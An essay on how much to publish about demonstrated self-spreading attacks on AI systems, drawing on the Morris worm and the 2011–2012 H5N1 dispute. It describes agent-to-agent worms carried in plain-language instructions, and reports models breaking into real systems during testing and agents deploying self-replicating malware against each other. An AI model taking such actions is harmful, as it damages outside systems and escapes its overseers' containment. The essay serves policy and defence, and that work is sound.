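# Publication norms for demonstrations of self-propagating attacks on AI systems

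## What is published when a self-spreading attack is demonstrated

A self-propagating attack, once started, copies itself to new computer systems without further human action. A program that does this is called a worm. Worms have spread on the internet since 1988, and in 2026 several research groups showed that they can also spread between AI systems, or use an AI system to work out how to spread across ordinary networks. Each group then had to decide how much of its work to publish.

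Publication norms are the customs and rules by which researchers, universities, journals and conferences decide what to publish about a demonstrated attack. Defenders need to know about an attack to prepare for it, but a full account also gives instructions for carrying it out. Biologists argued over the same problem in 2011 and 2012, when two research groups wanted to publish papers on H5N1 bird flu. Computer security researchers face a smaller version of it whenever they find a flaw in software.

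### The vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker can use. An exploit is working code or input that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is a software change that removes the flaw. A proof of concept is a demonstration that an attack is possible. It may be a few lines of code or a whole working worm, so readers can infer little about its danger from the term alone.

People often use "worm" and "virus" interchangeably. GAO (1989), the auditing office of the US Congress, followed popular use by writing "virus" throughout its report on a worm, but it noted a subtle difference. A worm spreads on its own, while a virus in the narrow sense needs a person, usually an unwitting one, to pass it along. Others distinguish the two by whether the program attaches itself to the operating system. GAO's distinction is the useful one for publication, because an attack that needs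 a person to click on something may not spread.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as an email account or a web browser, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and run. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a request or close an account, but the maker of an open-weight model can do neither once someone has a copy. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* adds that users can remove the model's safeguards.

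Dual-use research is research done for a legitimate purpose whose results could also be used to cause harm. The computer scientist David Lie uses the term more loosely in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026), calling AI-driven attack technology "dual use" because the ability to find weaknesses also helps people repair them. His point is hopeful, but it is about the technology and leaves open whether a particular paper will reach the people doing the repairs before it reaches anyone else.

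### Agent-to-agent attacks and AI-driven worms

In an agent-to-agent attack, the victims are AI agents or assistants, and each passes the attack to the next. *AgentWorm* (2026), a paper from five universities in China and Singapore, reports such an attack on a controlled testbed. In an AI-driven worm, a language model plans the attack and the victims are ordinary computers. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues describe a prototype built at the University of Toronto in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. The Hacker News, a security news site, treats the two attacks as different in kind because the Toronto worm uses the model to carry out the attack rather than targeting it.

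Agent-to-agent attacks are the main subject here. AI-driven worms are included because researchers who demonstrate them face the same choice about what to publish, and the technical difference affects that choice less than one might expect. The difference does affect who can repair the damage. The operator of an AI agent may be able to change its settings, but an AI-driven worm may reach a camera or printer whose owner has never thought about AI.

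### Six things a publication can contain

A paper demonstrating a self-spreading attack, along with the material released with it, may contain any of the following, listed roughly from least to most useful to an attacker.

1. The claim that the attack is possible. *AgentWorm* opens with one: the first self-replicating worm against an agent framework in real production use. Defenders learn that they have something to prepare for. Attackers learn that the effort wouldn't be wasted.

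2. Measured results, meaning how far the attack spread, how fast, and how often it failed. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report that a small model managed to get a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Figures like that let a defender judge how urgent the matter is.

3. Defensive advice: which settings to change, which signs of intrusion to look for, which systems to separate from one another.

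4. The test environment, which is the simulated network or group of agents on which the authors ran the attack. Other researchers need it to check the results and to compare defences under the same conditions. An attacker could use it to rehearse in private.

5. A description of the method, detailed enough for a skilled reader to rebuild the attack. Reviewers want this more than anything else on the list, since without it they have to take much of the paper on trust.

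6. Working code. Somebody who has the code no longer needs the skill to write it, and may not even need to understand it.

Each step up the list tends to save an attacker more work. An attacker with only a claim must still do nearly all of the work, one with a description of the method must still build and debug the attack, and one with the code may only need to run it. The step from description to code probably makes the largest difference, because many more people can run a program than can write one from a description.

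Still, the order can vary from case to case, and defensive advice is one example. *AgentWorm* surveys publicly visible configurations and finds that none enabled the controls that could have stopped the spread. The finding gives operators a reason to check their settings immediately, but attackers also learn from it that such systems are exposed, and they may value that more than a description of a test network.

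Measured results can also become riskier to publish when they are broken down by model. Defenders can use a table of these results to see how widespread the ability is, but attackers can use it to choose which models to focus on. In agent-to-agent attacks, there may be no difference between the method and the code, because language models take instructions in ordinary language. The text that carries an attack may itself be the working attack, and an author who quotes it as an illustration has then released the code without meaning to.

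The risk of publishing part of an attack depends largely on how scarce that part is. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* models the risk of data-damaging worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, which both spread in 2017, and identifies the main bottleneck as "elite exploits", which need no action by a user, give the attacker extensive control, and work against widely used software. If attackers lack such an exploit, publishing one matters more than publishing everything else together. If a worm relies on flaws that are already public, a single exploit adds little, and it may be more important to withhold the method of combining the parts. A rule of always releasing the method and never the code would therefore lead to releasing the more dangerous part in some cases.

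### The Morris worm of 1988

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, then a network of some 60,000 computers. He aimed to demonstrate that security on computer networks was inadequate, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal against conviction. He tried to keep the worm from being noticed and from piling up on any one machine. But he underestimated how quickly the copies would multiply, and computers across the country slowed down or crashed. When Morris saw the damage, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

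Nobody knows how many machines the worm reached. GAO traced the usual figure of 6,000 to a guess that a tenth of the computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were infected. Somebody then applied that proportion to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly estimated that the worm reached 1,000 to 3,000 machines and cost between $100,000 and $10 million. It destroyed no files, and university experts had removed it from most sites within about two days. Computer experts told GAO that a slightly altered version could have erased files or gone unnoticed for weeks.

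Morris released his worm as working code on other people's machines before any defensive advice came out, which is the wrong order for a publication. He had also made the program hard to read, so the people cleaning up had to work out the method for themselves. No one proposes to publish that way now, but the episode shows several reasons why findings about self-propagating attacks need more care than findings about a single flaw.

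### Why spreading changes the question

A worm released from one computer spreads harm to systems its author may never have heard of, whereas someone using an ordinary exploit has to choose each victim or write code that does. Zhou and Freeman expect that a worm carrying a small AI model might spread slowly, doubling in number over a period of days. If it doubled every three days, a figure chosen only for illustration, one copy would become about a thousand in a month and about a million in two, provided it didn't run out of vulnerable machines first.

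That growth affects how to assess the risk from a paper's readers. If 10,000 people read a full description of an attack, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of releasing a working copy, the expected number of releases is one. The chance of at least one release is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63 per cent. A single release of an ordinary exploit harms only the victims its user targets, whereas a single release of a worm might reach a large share of the vulnerable systems in existence. These numbers are invented, and most real readers could never build a working copy. Still, evidence that nearly all of a paper's readers are harmless is less reassuring when the paper is about a worm.

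Nor can anyone recall a release. This is true of the paper, since a retraction does nothing to the copies already on readers' disks, and it may be true of the worm as well. Zhou and Freeman point out that a model copying itself across household devices would be hard to shut down because there is no central point to switch off. Morris knew exactly how to stop his own worm and still couldn't get the instructions out in time. An author who publishes too little can always publish more later, which gives some reason to start with less. (It isn't a decisive reason: defenders lose time while they wait.)

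Demonstrations can also cause harm by accident. Morris intended a demonstration, but his mistake about the rate of copying caused roughly the disruption an attacker would have wanted. Professional laboratories make mistakes too. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic, the AI company, and a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet, and that models under test then broke into real systems. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, three organisations were affected. The earliest incident dated from April, and the company found all three by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, then disclosed them at the end of July. These were reported as break-ins, not as the release of a worm, but worm experiments depend on the same kind of containment.

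An accident may happen without anyone setting out to build a worm. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of one model, each on its own simulated computer, received competing goals for the same piece of software. The agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another, with no outside attacker involved. Bad intentions are therefore only part of the risk of publishing. Some readers will try to reproduce a result in good faith but with weaker containment than the original experiment had, and checking readers' motives would not stop any of them.

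The last difficulty is that often no single company can fix the flaw. Security researchers usually rely on coordinated disclosure, in which they first tell those who can fix a flaw, then publish after a fix or a deadline. This works best when one company makes the software and can patch it. Even in 1988 the arrangement was unreliable. GAO found that no organisation was responsible for the internet as a whole, and that users who spotted the worm didn't know whom to tell. More than a month later, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied patches. One large vendor explained that a single fix required about a dozen patches for its various machines. Patches also help only those who install them. In one break-in that followed the worm, the intruders used a known hole that already had a fix.

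Responsibility is divided even further for AI agents. One company may train the model, another may write the software that turns it into an agent, and a third, the operator, may decide which tools to connect and which protections to switch on. In the deployments that *AgentWorm* surveyed, some useful controls were already available but operators had not enabled them. A researcher who wanted to warn everyone able to act on that finding would have to write to every operator, which would amount to publishing it.

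## The dispute over the H5N1 papers, 2011 to 2013

In 2011 two groups of virologists had a result that health officials needed to know about, but that could also have helped someone make a dangerous virus. The dispute over their papers ran from September 2011 to June 2012, and a court case about one of them continued until 2015. During the dispute, the US government tried to arrange a compromise in which the finding would be published and the method shared only privately, with those who needed it, but the attempt failed, largely for practical reasons.

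### Two manuscripts and a conference talk

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that rarely infects people and very rarely passes between them. About 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it had died. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp 2012) notes that many dispute that figure because people who fall ill and never see a doctor aren't counted. Until 2011 nobody knew whether the virus could evolve to spread among mammals.

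Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a modified virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, had funded both studies.

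Fouchier announced his result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011, before anyone had reviewed the papers for security. Murdock and Koepsell (2014), in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, recount that he called the experiment "stupid" and the result "very bad news", and that he described the virus as probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make. Newspapers reported the announcement, and biosecurity experts objected to both the research and the plan to publish it. Because the claim that such a virus was possible was already public, people could only argue about whether to withhold the rest.

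Ehrlich (2014) writes in *H5N1* that White House security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge, was a member of the NSABB. The government had set up the board after the anthrax attacks of 2001 to advise on dual-use biology, and its members held security clearances.

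*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) points out that the board could advise but had no legal authority to stop the papers or order changes. Journals had turned down such requests before. In 2005 HHS asked a journal not to publish a paper about the vulnerability of the US milk supply to a deliberate attack, and according to Holtcamp the journal published it anyway.

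The board also reviewed the work very late, after the papers were written and one author had spoken to the press. Ehrlich thinks the studies should have raised concern much earlier, because they fell within categories of experiment that a National Research Council report had singled out in 2004 and the board itself had singled out in 2007. Reviewers at the proposal stage could have considered whether to do the experiments, or how to report them if they worked, but in late 2011 the board could only consider how much of a finished result to publish.

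### The advice of December 2011

The board and its working group spent hundreds of hours reviewing the two papers in private. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), issued on 20 December, reported that the board had advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and any other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board also wanted the authors to explain the purpose of the work and the safety precautions they had taken. HHS agreed and passed the advice on to the authors and editors, describing it as non-binding.

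Berns and Casadevall (2012), with 20 other board members, explained the board's unanimous position in *Science* six weeks later. The members thought the possible harm was unusually large and raised the prospect of a pandemic deadlier than the one of 1918. They also thought the public benefited mainly from learning that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, because governments could now prepare for the same thing to happen in nature. On that view, the journals could leave out the details of the method, which carried most of the danger, and still provide most of the benefit by publishing the conclusion.

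The board's members knew that their recommendation was unprecedented in the life sciences. In 2005 the same board had reviewed papers on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus and concluded that the authors should publish openly. In 2011 the board was worried about deliberate misuse. It also feared that a full account would prompt more laboratories to work on the viruses, making an accidental release more likely, according to Butler in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

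However, the board wanted to remove genetic details that some health officials needed. Knowing that H5N1 can become airborne among mammals gives an official a reason to stockpile vaccine, but working out which of this year's samples are closest to making that change requires the genetic details. The board's members knew this, and their advice assumed that someone would find a way to send the details to the people who needed them. Without a way to do that, the advice was much harder to defend.

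Both journals agreed in principle to cut details from the papers, but only if the government set up a system for sharing the full versions. Holtcamp reports that *Science* asked for a "written, transparent plan" for giving the information to every responsible scientist who requested it for their work. The government said it was working on one.

### The researchers' pause

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced that they would stop certain experiments for 60 days. NIH (2012) welcomed the decision and said that US agencies would observe the pause too. It covered work that makes highly dangerous bird flu viruses spread more easily among mammals, along with any experiments on H5N1 viruses already known to spread between ferrets. (Accounts differ on how many people signed. Epstein counts 39, the board later counted 36.)

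The researchers wanted time for a public discussion of the work, but pausing experiments did not settle what should happen to the two papers on finished experiments. The board had discussed a different kind of moratorium, in which scientists would withhold the results of such work until they agreed on how to handle them. The researchers had not committed to that. The journals separately chose to delay publication.

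The researchers extended the pause from 60 days to a year. After some months, three leading members of the group called for work to resume, saying that some countries now had suitable conditions in place and others nearly did. The signatories declared the pause over in January 2013, when both papers had been in print for more than six months.

### The Geneva meeting of February 2012

The World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012 to decide what to do about the papers. Fouchier and Kawaoka attended, as did their American funders, the chair of the NSABB, editors from both journals, and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read the full and redacted versions of each paper.

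They then tried to work out how private sharing would operate. The WHO's report of the meeting, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), lists the questions they faced: who would qualify for the withheld details and on what criteria, which organisation would decide, how it would send the material securely, and whether the recipients could keep it confidential. The laboratories that needed the information were in many countries with different laws, and no existing body was responsible for vetting them. The group agreed that nobody could build such a system quickly enough for the health agencies that urgently needed the data, so redaction was "not viable" for these two papers. It accepted that the world might want such a system later.

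Some participants also objected that redaction wouldn't hide much. Neither group had used novel methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out the missing details. This problem is more serious than the lack of a distribution system, because more time wouldn't solve it. It isn't decisive, though, because redaction can still slow down less skilled readers. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist and fierce critic of the experiments, told Butler that redaction wasn't worth the trouble because many flu researchers had already seen the papers.

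The WHO also had its own interest in the outcome. In 2011, after years of negotiation, its member states had adopted a framework under which countries where dangerous flu viruses occur share samples and receive part of the benefits. On 30 December the WHO had warned that the H5N1 research must not undermine this agreement. Withholding results from countries that supply the viruses would strain it. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant quoted in CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012), thought that this interest and the number of scientists at the Geneva meeting would tilt the group against restrictions. He argued that society should decide how safe is safe enough, because that is a question about values, and that the experts at the meeting had a stake in the answer.

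Most participants at the meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, during which the WHO and others would explain the research to the public and review its safety. The two who did not support full publication were Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that had funded the studies. David Fidler, a specialist in security law, told Butler that the deadlock remained because the US government had not changed its position and the other participants seemed to be waiting for it to do so.

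### The reversal of March 2012

The US government asked the board to reconsider. The board met on 29 and 30 March to review revised versions of both manuscripts, and voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's, once he had made some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons.

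The members' understanding of Fouchier's virus had changed. In January they had written that one of the modified viruses remained highly pathogenic, meaning able to cause severe disease. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, now said that the revised paper would make clear that ferrets which caught the virus through the air had not died. According to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012), Alberts explained that the virus had killed only animals that the researchers dosed directly, at extremely high levels. The majority concluded that the papers did not appear to describe a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air, and that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term.

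The board had also heard unpublished findings on how H5N1 was evolving in the wild. These persuaded the majority that knowing the specific genetic changes might help health agencies judge which circulating strains posed the most risk and choose strains for vaccine development. The majority added that refusing to share could damage international cooperation on flu, because other countries might see the United States as withholding information that would protect them. It also noted that both groups had worked under rigorous safety conditions.

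Security officials gave the board a classified briefing, so outsiders cannot tell how much it mattered.

The private channel still did not exist. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) records that when members asked about it, officials said the government was exploring the idea but had not found a workable mechanism. Kenneth Berns, who was on the board, told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for getting the details to those who needed them, and that "no agency was willing to take it on." Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports that officials had in effect ruled out redaction, so members had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

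A member who still thought redaction was the best answer could not vote for it and had to choose the less bad of the two remaining options. The 12 votes to publish Fouchier's paper therefore don't show that 12 members had come to think the details harmless. Some may still have preferred the December plan if anyone had been able to carry it out. But the lack of a private channel can't explain everything, because neither paper had one, and all six members who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper voted to publish Kawaoka's. The new information seems to have satisfied everybody about Kawaoka's paper.

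The majority still supported withholding some findings. It expected that other findings would soon appear which only certain researchers and officials should see, and it urged the government to build a secure way to share them. It also said that Fouchier's paper must not include additional information that would enable someone to construct a virus both highly pathogenic and airborne among mammals. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) suggests that this referred to a further result which Fouchier had described at the meeting but left out of the manuscript. So "full publication" of Fouchier's paper meant publishing its data, methods and conclusions after some clarifications, with a limit on what he could add.

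### The case against publishing

The six members in the minority had read the same data and heard the same briefings, but concluded that Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling" and that someone could misuse it in the near term. The modified viruses spread between ferrets through the air and seemed to be as pathogenic as the original strain, which is highly pathogenic in people. Kawaoka used less virulent strains, so the minority was willing to see his paper published.

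Both sides could cite the clarification that the modified virus, like the natural one, killed ferrets only when researchers dosed them directly. The majority took this to mean that the airborne virus had not proved deadly. The minority could answer that a virus no less dangerous to ferrets than natural H5N1 might be no less dangerous to people, and natural H5N1 had killed more than half of its known human victims. Experiments on ferrets could not settle which reading was right for humans. The board later said of its split vote that such assessments ultimately depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

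The minority also doubted the benefits. Viruses in nature might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, so officials watching for the published changes might miss more important ones. Existing surveillance was also too weak to catch a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread. The minority granted that there might be benefits, but thought health agencies were unlikely to realise them fully in the near term. It agreed with the majority that international cooperation was important and that a secure way to share sensitive results was needed.

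One of the six, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, went further in a letter to NIH that leaked in April. He believed that officials had designed the agenda to produce the outcome it did, although he said he wasn't suggesting a sinister motive. He thought they had wanted a way out of a dilemma more than a careful weighing of risks and benefits, and he wrote that the board had only "kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript." CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), published by the research centre Osterholm directs, summarises his complaints. He objected that the experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the work did the same kind of research and would be affected by the decision, and that nobody from frontline surveillance spoke. He said the security briefing was one of the most incomplete he had ever heard and did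 not cover irresponsible researchers who might repeat the experiments without proper precautions.

Amy Patterson, the NIH official who had received the letter, answered it point by point. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports her main replies. She said the board had considered new manuscripts, so nobody had asked it to reverse its view of the old ones. NIH had sent out the draft agenda a week before the meeting and had no record of Osterholm commenting or suggesting other experts. Many members had told her they found the security briefing thorough and helpful. A US Department of Agriculture official and a senior WHO official had been there to speak about surveillance.

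Patterson's reply is convincing on procedure, because Osterholm had a chance to object beforehand and apparently didn't take it. It is less convincing on expertise. Two senior officials are not the same as people who collect samples in the affected countries, and she answered the complaint about conflicted advisers by pointing to the board's own expertise. NIH also had a conflict of interest that no change to the agenda could have removed, since it had funded the research and organised the meeting that would advise on publishing it. Ehrlich, who voted with Osterholm, later argued that a funding agency has a built-in interest in seeing its research published, and proposed an independent commission with its own staff and budget, in which the agency that had funded a study would have only a limited part in discussing it.

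She also thought that secrecy had hurt the board. Its members could not reply to leaks and mistaken press reports without breaking confidentiality, and people who had never read the manuscripts spoke instead. Any panel that reviews dangerous findings in private would have this problem.

On 20 April Francis Collins, the director of NIH, announced that he and the HHS Secretary accepted the majority's advice and agreed that the journals should publish both papers in full. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) cited the value of the data for surveillance and preparedness. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May.

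### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier still needed permission from the Dutch government, which considered sending his paper to *Science* an export. The European Society for Virology's *ESV letter on Gain of function GOF research in Virology* (2015) explains that the government relied on a 2009 European Union regulation meant to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) puts the possible penalty for publishing without a licence at six years in prison and a fine of $102,000.

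Fouchier was defiant at first, but applied for the licence under protest. CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported on 27 April that Henk Bleker, the minister for agriculture and foreign trade, had granted it. *Science* published Fouchier's paper on 22 June.

The virologists' society blames the licence for the seven-week gap between the two papers. The licence can explain at most part of the gap, since Fouchier had it before Kawaoka's paper came out. Fouchier's paper also needed the clarifications the NSABB had asked for, and *Science* had said on 30 March that it would need more peer review and editing.

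Erasmus then took the government to court over the principle. On 20 September 2013 the District Court of North Holland ruled for the government. The judges held that publishing without a permit would have broken the European rules, according to DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013), and Fouchier said he was "stunned". The ruling meant similar H5N1 studies in the Netherlands would also need a permit.

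On 15 July 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling against Erasmus, but it did not decide whether a government may require a licence for a scientific paper. The court held that because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received one, there was nothing left to dispute, and the lower court should never have taken the case. Another researcher with such a paper would still not have known whether the law required a licence, and could have got a court to decide only by being refused one or by publishing without one.

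Officials and commentators also cited American and Dutch export controls on sensitive information as one of the obstacles to the compromise, which involved sharing the withheld details with selected scientists abroad. A researcher who wanted to send an unpublished attack to a trusted colleague in another country might face a similar problem, depending on what the rules cover.

### Did full publication help?

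The American government justified full publication largely by its benefits. Assessing the evidence for those benefits means comparing full publication with a redacted paper, from which everyone would still have learned that H5N1 could become transmissible among mammals. Full publication added the specific genetic changes and the methods, so its extra benefit depends on what health agencies could do with those.

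The main claimed benefit was better surveillance. The participants in Geneva thought that laboratories could check samples from birds and people for the published changes and so detect a dangerous strain earlier. Collins said that the information had "direct applicability" to surveillance. The board's majority wrote more cautiously that the data may help and that the idea needed more validation. Osterholm reported that experts at the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told him that the data would not fundamentally change practice in the affected countries without major new resources. That objection seems strong, because a list of changes to look for is of little use to a country that collects few samples or gets the results after the virus has spread elsewhere.

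The claim about vaccines was weaker from the start. The Geneva group said only that the findings might aid vaccine development. Osterholm complained that the board saw no data on the subject in March and that leading experts were sceptical. In November 2012, five months after the second paper appeared, the NSABB still described the available countermeasures against H5N1 as inadequate for a widespread emergency. Five months is too short to develop and stockpile a vaccine, so this is weak evidence against publication, but it doesn't support the claim either.

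These were all predictions, and some rested on field data that the public could not see. Good evidence that full publication had helped would be a case in which a laboratory recognised a worrying strain because of the published genetic changes, and officials acted sooner as a result. The case would also need to include some reason to think the laboratory couldn't have got the details privately, which is hard to establish because so many flu researchers had seen the papers before publication. The officials who approved publication in April 2012 could not yet have had such a case.

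The argument from cooperation doesn't depend on the data being useful. If countries that supply virus samples believe that rich countries keep the results to themselves, they may stop supplying them, and surveillance will suffer however good the published data are. This was probably the best reason for publishing in full, though it too rested on a guess about how governments would react.

Sandman thought the papers' one undisputed benefit was that they might have alerted people to the danger of a natural H5N1 pandemic. He told CIDRAP News in February 2012 that the argument over research and publication had drowned out that warning.

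## How biosecurity review bodies work

The NSABB saw the H5N1 papers after both experiments were over, when it could only advise on how much to publish. The US government has since moved most of its review to the point when a scientist applies for funding. Reviewers can then reject an experiment, change it, or agree with the researcher in advance on how to report the results. But they have to guess what the results will be, and a scientist who doesn't need government money may never go through this review.

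The government concentrates on funding partly because it has little power over a finished paper and can much more easily attach conditions to a grant. Since 1985, its policy has been to classify federally funded basic research that needs to be secret and leave the rest unrestricted.

### From finished papers to proposals

The White House issued the first government-wide policy on dual-use biology on 29 March 2012, the day the NSABB met to reconsider the H5N1 papers. Federal agencies had to check the research they funded, or were considering funding, against a list of 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. If a project matched, the agency and the researcher agreed on a plan to reduce the risk. If no plan seemed adequate, the agency could ask the researcher to redact the paper, classify the work, or stop paying for it.

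Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes two further documents issued in February 2013, a month after the flu researchers ended their pause. One required HHS to review certain H5N1 proposals before funding them. The other was a draft of rules for universities. The final version, issued in September 2014, required universities to set up their own review committees.

A month later the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and asked scientists already doing such work to pause it. Accidents involving anthrax and flu at federal laboratories that summer had prompted the decision. The funding pause lasted until December 2017, when HHS adopted a framework under which a panel reviewed proposals likely to create more dangerous versions of potential pandemic pathogens. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects over the following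 years. Its first approvals included flu work by Kawaoka and Fouchier, and the public learned of them from a news report.

The NSABB advises on the rules. It has no standing duty to read papers or approve grants, and it looks at a particular manuscript only when the government asks. During the funding pause it studied how to oversee gain-of-function research, and in 2016 it recommended extra review before funding for a small group of the riskiest studies. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2023), it began work on another set of reforms in January 2020, put them aside so that its members could work on the pandemic, and issued them three years later. The board's schedule supports what Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee, that policy processes seldom move as quickly as science and technology.

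Those reforms led to a new policy in May 2024, which merged the earlier ones and divided the research it covered into dual-use research of concern and work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The second category needed a higher level of review. According to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), more studies would need special review than before, though fewer than the government had proposed the previous year. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, gave the policy an A minus. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that he found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the government wouldn't give the public detailed information about risky projects.

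The 2024 US policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. In June, NIH's *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) put the order into practice. NIH would end its support for such research in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend it everywhere else. The University of Maine told its researchers that grant holders had until the end of June to review their own projects.

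The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released eight days later. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes a move from a limited list of pathogens to judging research by its possible consequences. The policy also bans federal funding for one class of research, whereas earlier policies mostly called for closer review.

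### A proposal under the 2026 policy

Suppose a university virologist wants federal money for a study that might, as a side effect, change which animals a virus can infect. Before applying, the virologist has to decide which of three classes the study belongs to.

The first class is dangerous gain-of-function research, which the government will not fund. The research must seek, achieve or carry a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, which include making an agent more harmful, helping it to spread, changing its range of hosts, weakening the protection that vaccines give, and bringing back an extinct agent. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or serious losses to farming. The second class is potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which "could potentially result" in one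 of the same outcomes and in such consequences. The government may fund it after review. All other research follows the normal route, though separate restrictions apply to research abroad.

An experiment like Fouchier's, which aimed to make a flu virus spread between mammals, would presumably be banned. The virologist's study, with its uncertain side effect, looks like potential dangerous gain-of-function research.

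The virologist attests to this judgement in writing. An official designated by the university certifies that the application is accurate. The university must also have a review committee of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences and no conflict of interest, and it can require them to sign non-disclosure agreements. The virologist and the committee prepare a first analysis of risks and benefits and submit it with the proposal.

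If the funding agency likes the proposal, it asks for a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must describe changes to the experiment to keep it from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research, and safeguards such as cybersecurity, restricted laboratory access, and telling journal publishers about the work before submitting a manuscript. Applicants can't use the plan to argue for doing the banned research more safely.

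The agency passes these papers to the Independent Third-Party Review Body, a new body that serves the whole government. Its members will be officials and outside experts in fields from molecular biology and ethics to cybersecurity and law enforcement, and the government will publish their names. Intelligence and defence agencies will be able to contribute information. The body should make its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 days if an agency head obtains a faster review for a declared emergency or a critical national security need.

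The funding agency then makes the decision. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, has argued that agencies will no longer be able to judge their own work. This is partly right, since people outside the agency will now assess the risk. But the funding agencies are setting up the review body, and it gives them only a recommendation. The policy also doesn't give the body the separate staff and budget that Ehrlich had wanted for an independent commission.

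If the agency awards the grant, the virologist must follow the plan, and the university committee checks at least once a year. If the risk increases, the virologist must stop and report the increase. If the work appears to meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the virologist must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours.

A researcher whose proposal carries no such risk files a negative attestation, a written statement that the research falls into neither class. Funding agencies check the attestations on every proposal they are considering. The review body may also audit a random sample of up to 25 per cent of the negative attestations each year. There is no minimum, so the body could audit very few and still comply. Even at the maximum rate, the audit would miss three out of four mistaken attestations.

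The penalties are much heavier than anything the NSABB could threaten in 2011. A researcher or university that breaks the rules may lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Recipients must also confirm that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them, a term from the False Claims Act. Under that law, the government can sue for three times its losses when someone obtains its money by a false statement, so a careless attestation could cost a university far more than the grant.

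### What has taken effect

The policy gave funding agencies 90 days to establish the review body. It gave two different deadlines for their guidance to universities, 180 days in the opening section and 120 days in the implementation section. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day deadline. Universities have 180 days to set up their committees and start annual training.

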